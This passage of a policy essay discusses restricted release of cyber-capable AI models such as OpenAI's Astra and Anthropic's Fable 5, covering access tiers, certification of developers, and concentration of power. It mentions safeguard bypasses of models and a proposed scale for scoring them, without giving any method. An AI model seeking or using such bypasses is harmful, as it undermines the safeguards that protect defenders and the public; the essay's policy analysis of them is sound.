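OpenAI's handling of Astra combined precaution with a willingness to accept some risk. It slowed down in August because it could not rule out the Critical level, which is sensible if a few weeks of testing are likely to be informative. The tests confirmed the danger in September, but OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Someone following maximin would not have released it, since no safeguard is certain to hold. The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol was also a temporary precaution. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but accepted a phased release because the model might be more dangerous when combined with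 other tools.

### Who should control access

The case for restricted release is that many AI developers are expected to have similar models soon, so the people who maintain essential software should get to use one before attackers do. Firefox and Linux show that this can work where defenders have the staff to fix the flaws they find. The case is weaker for organisations that never get access, or that get a list of flaws but no help repairing them.

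In July 2026, critics argued that a widening gap between restricted and public models is dangerous. A bank that has seen only public models may prepare for weaker attacks than it could face, and outside researchers can't study dangers they can't observe. If a restricted capability then spreads suddenly, through theft or an open-weight release, most of society encounters it for the first time all at once. The gap shows some sign of widening. In May, OpenAI's special cyber model differed from the public one mainly in being more permissive. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra did not refuse.

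Independent testing can reduce this danger without giving everyone the model. After the December test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security. A small company can follow that advice without access to Astra's restricted functions. But the advice is much less useful to it than those functions would be, so there is still good reason to widen the defensive tiers quickly and treat each restriction as temporary.

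Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, opposes both government licensing of models and laissez-faire. In 2025 he proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

The Fable 5 episode shows the appeal of a middle course, because officials had the power to stop a model but no agreed way to judge whether a bypass was serious. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. A certifier using such a scale would probably have given the Amazon technique a low score before anyone lost access.

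Ball's scheme would still need a capable government office to supervise the certifiers, as Winter and Bullock say of private regulation in general. Developers could also refuse to take part. Protection from lawsuits gives them a reason to join, but it shifts some of the losses from misuse to the victims.

Restriction also concentrates power, and Ball's proposal only partly addresses this. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, many of them among the largest companies in the world. OpenAI did not name the 20 or so customers whom the Trump administration approved for GPT-5.6 Sol. The US government now helps decide who may use Claude to test power grids and banking systems, which puts operators abroad at a disadvantage if US officials distrust their government. In June the administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the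 order on Fable 5, but outsiders could not rule it out because officials gave no detailed reasons.

Vetted users depend on the developer too. In late October, OpenAI told members of its defensive programme that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that it would use their work to build competing products. Johnson reports that OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training and that it wanted the data only to prevent misuse. A developer can't detect misuse by vetted users without monitoring what they do, but the same monitoring lets it see valuable research by companies that may have no equally good model to turn to.

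Permanent secrecy would make these problems worse, but immediate open release would give up the head start. Published admission criteria, a deadline for each restriction and a right of appeal would limit the power of whoever controls access without giving the model to attackers. Anthropic has published criteria for its three tiers. Its statement on Fable 5 called for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models. The United States had no such process when the government issued its order.
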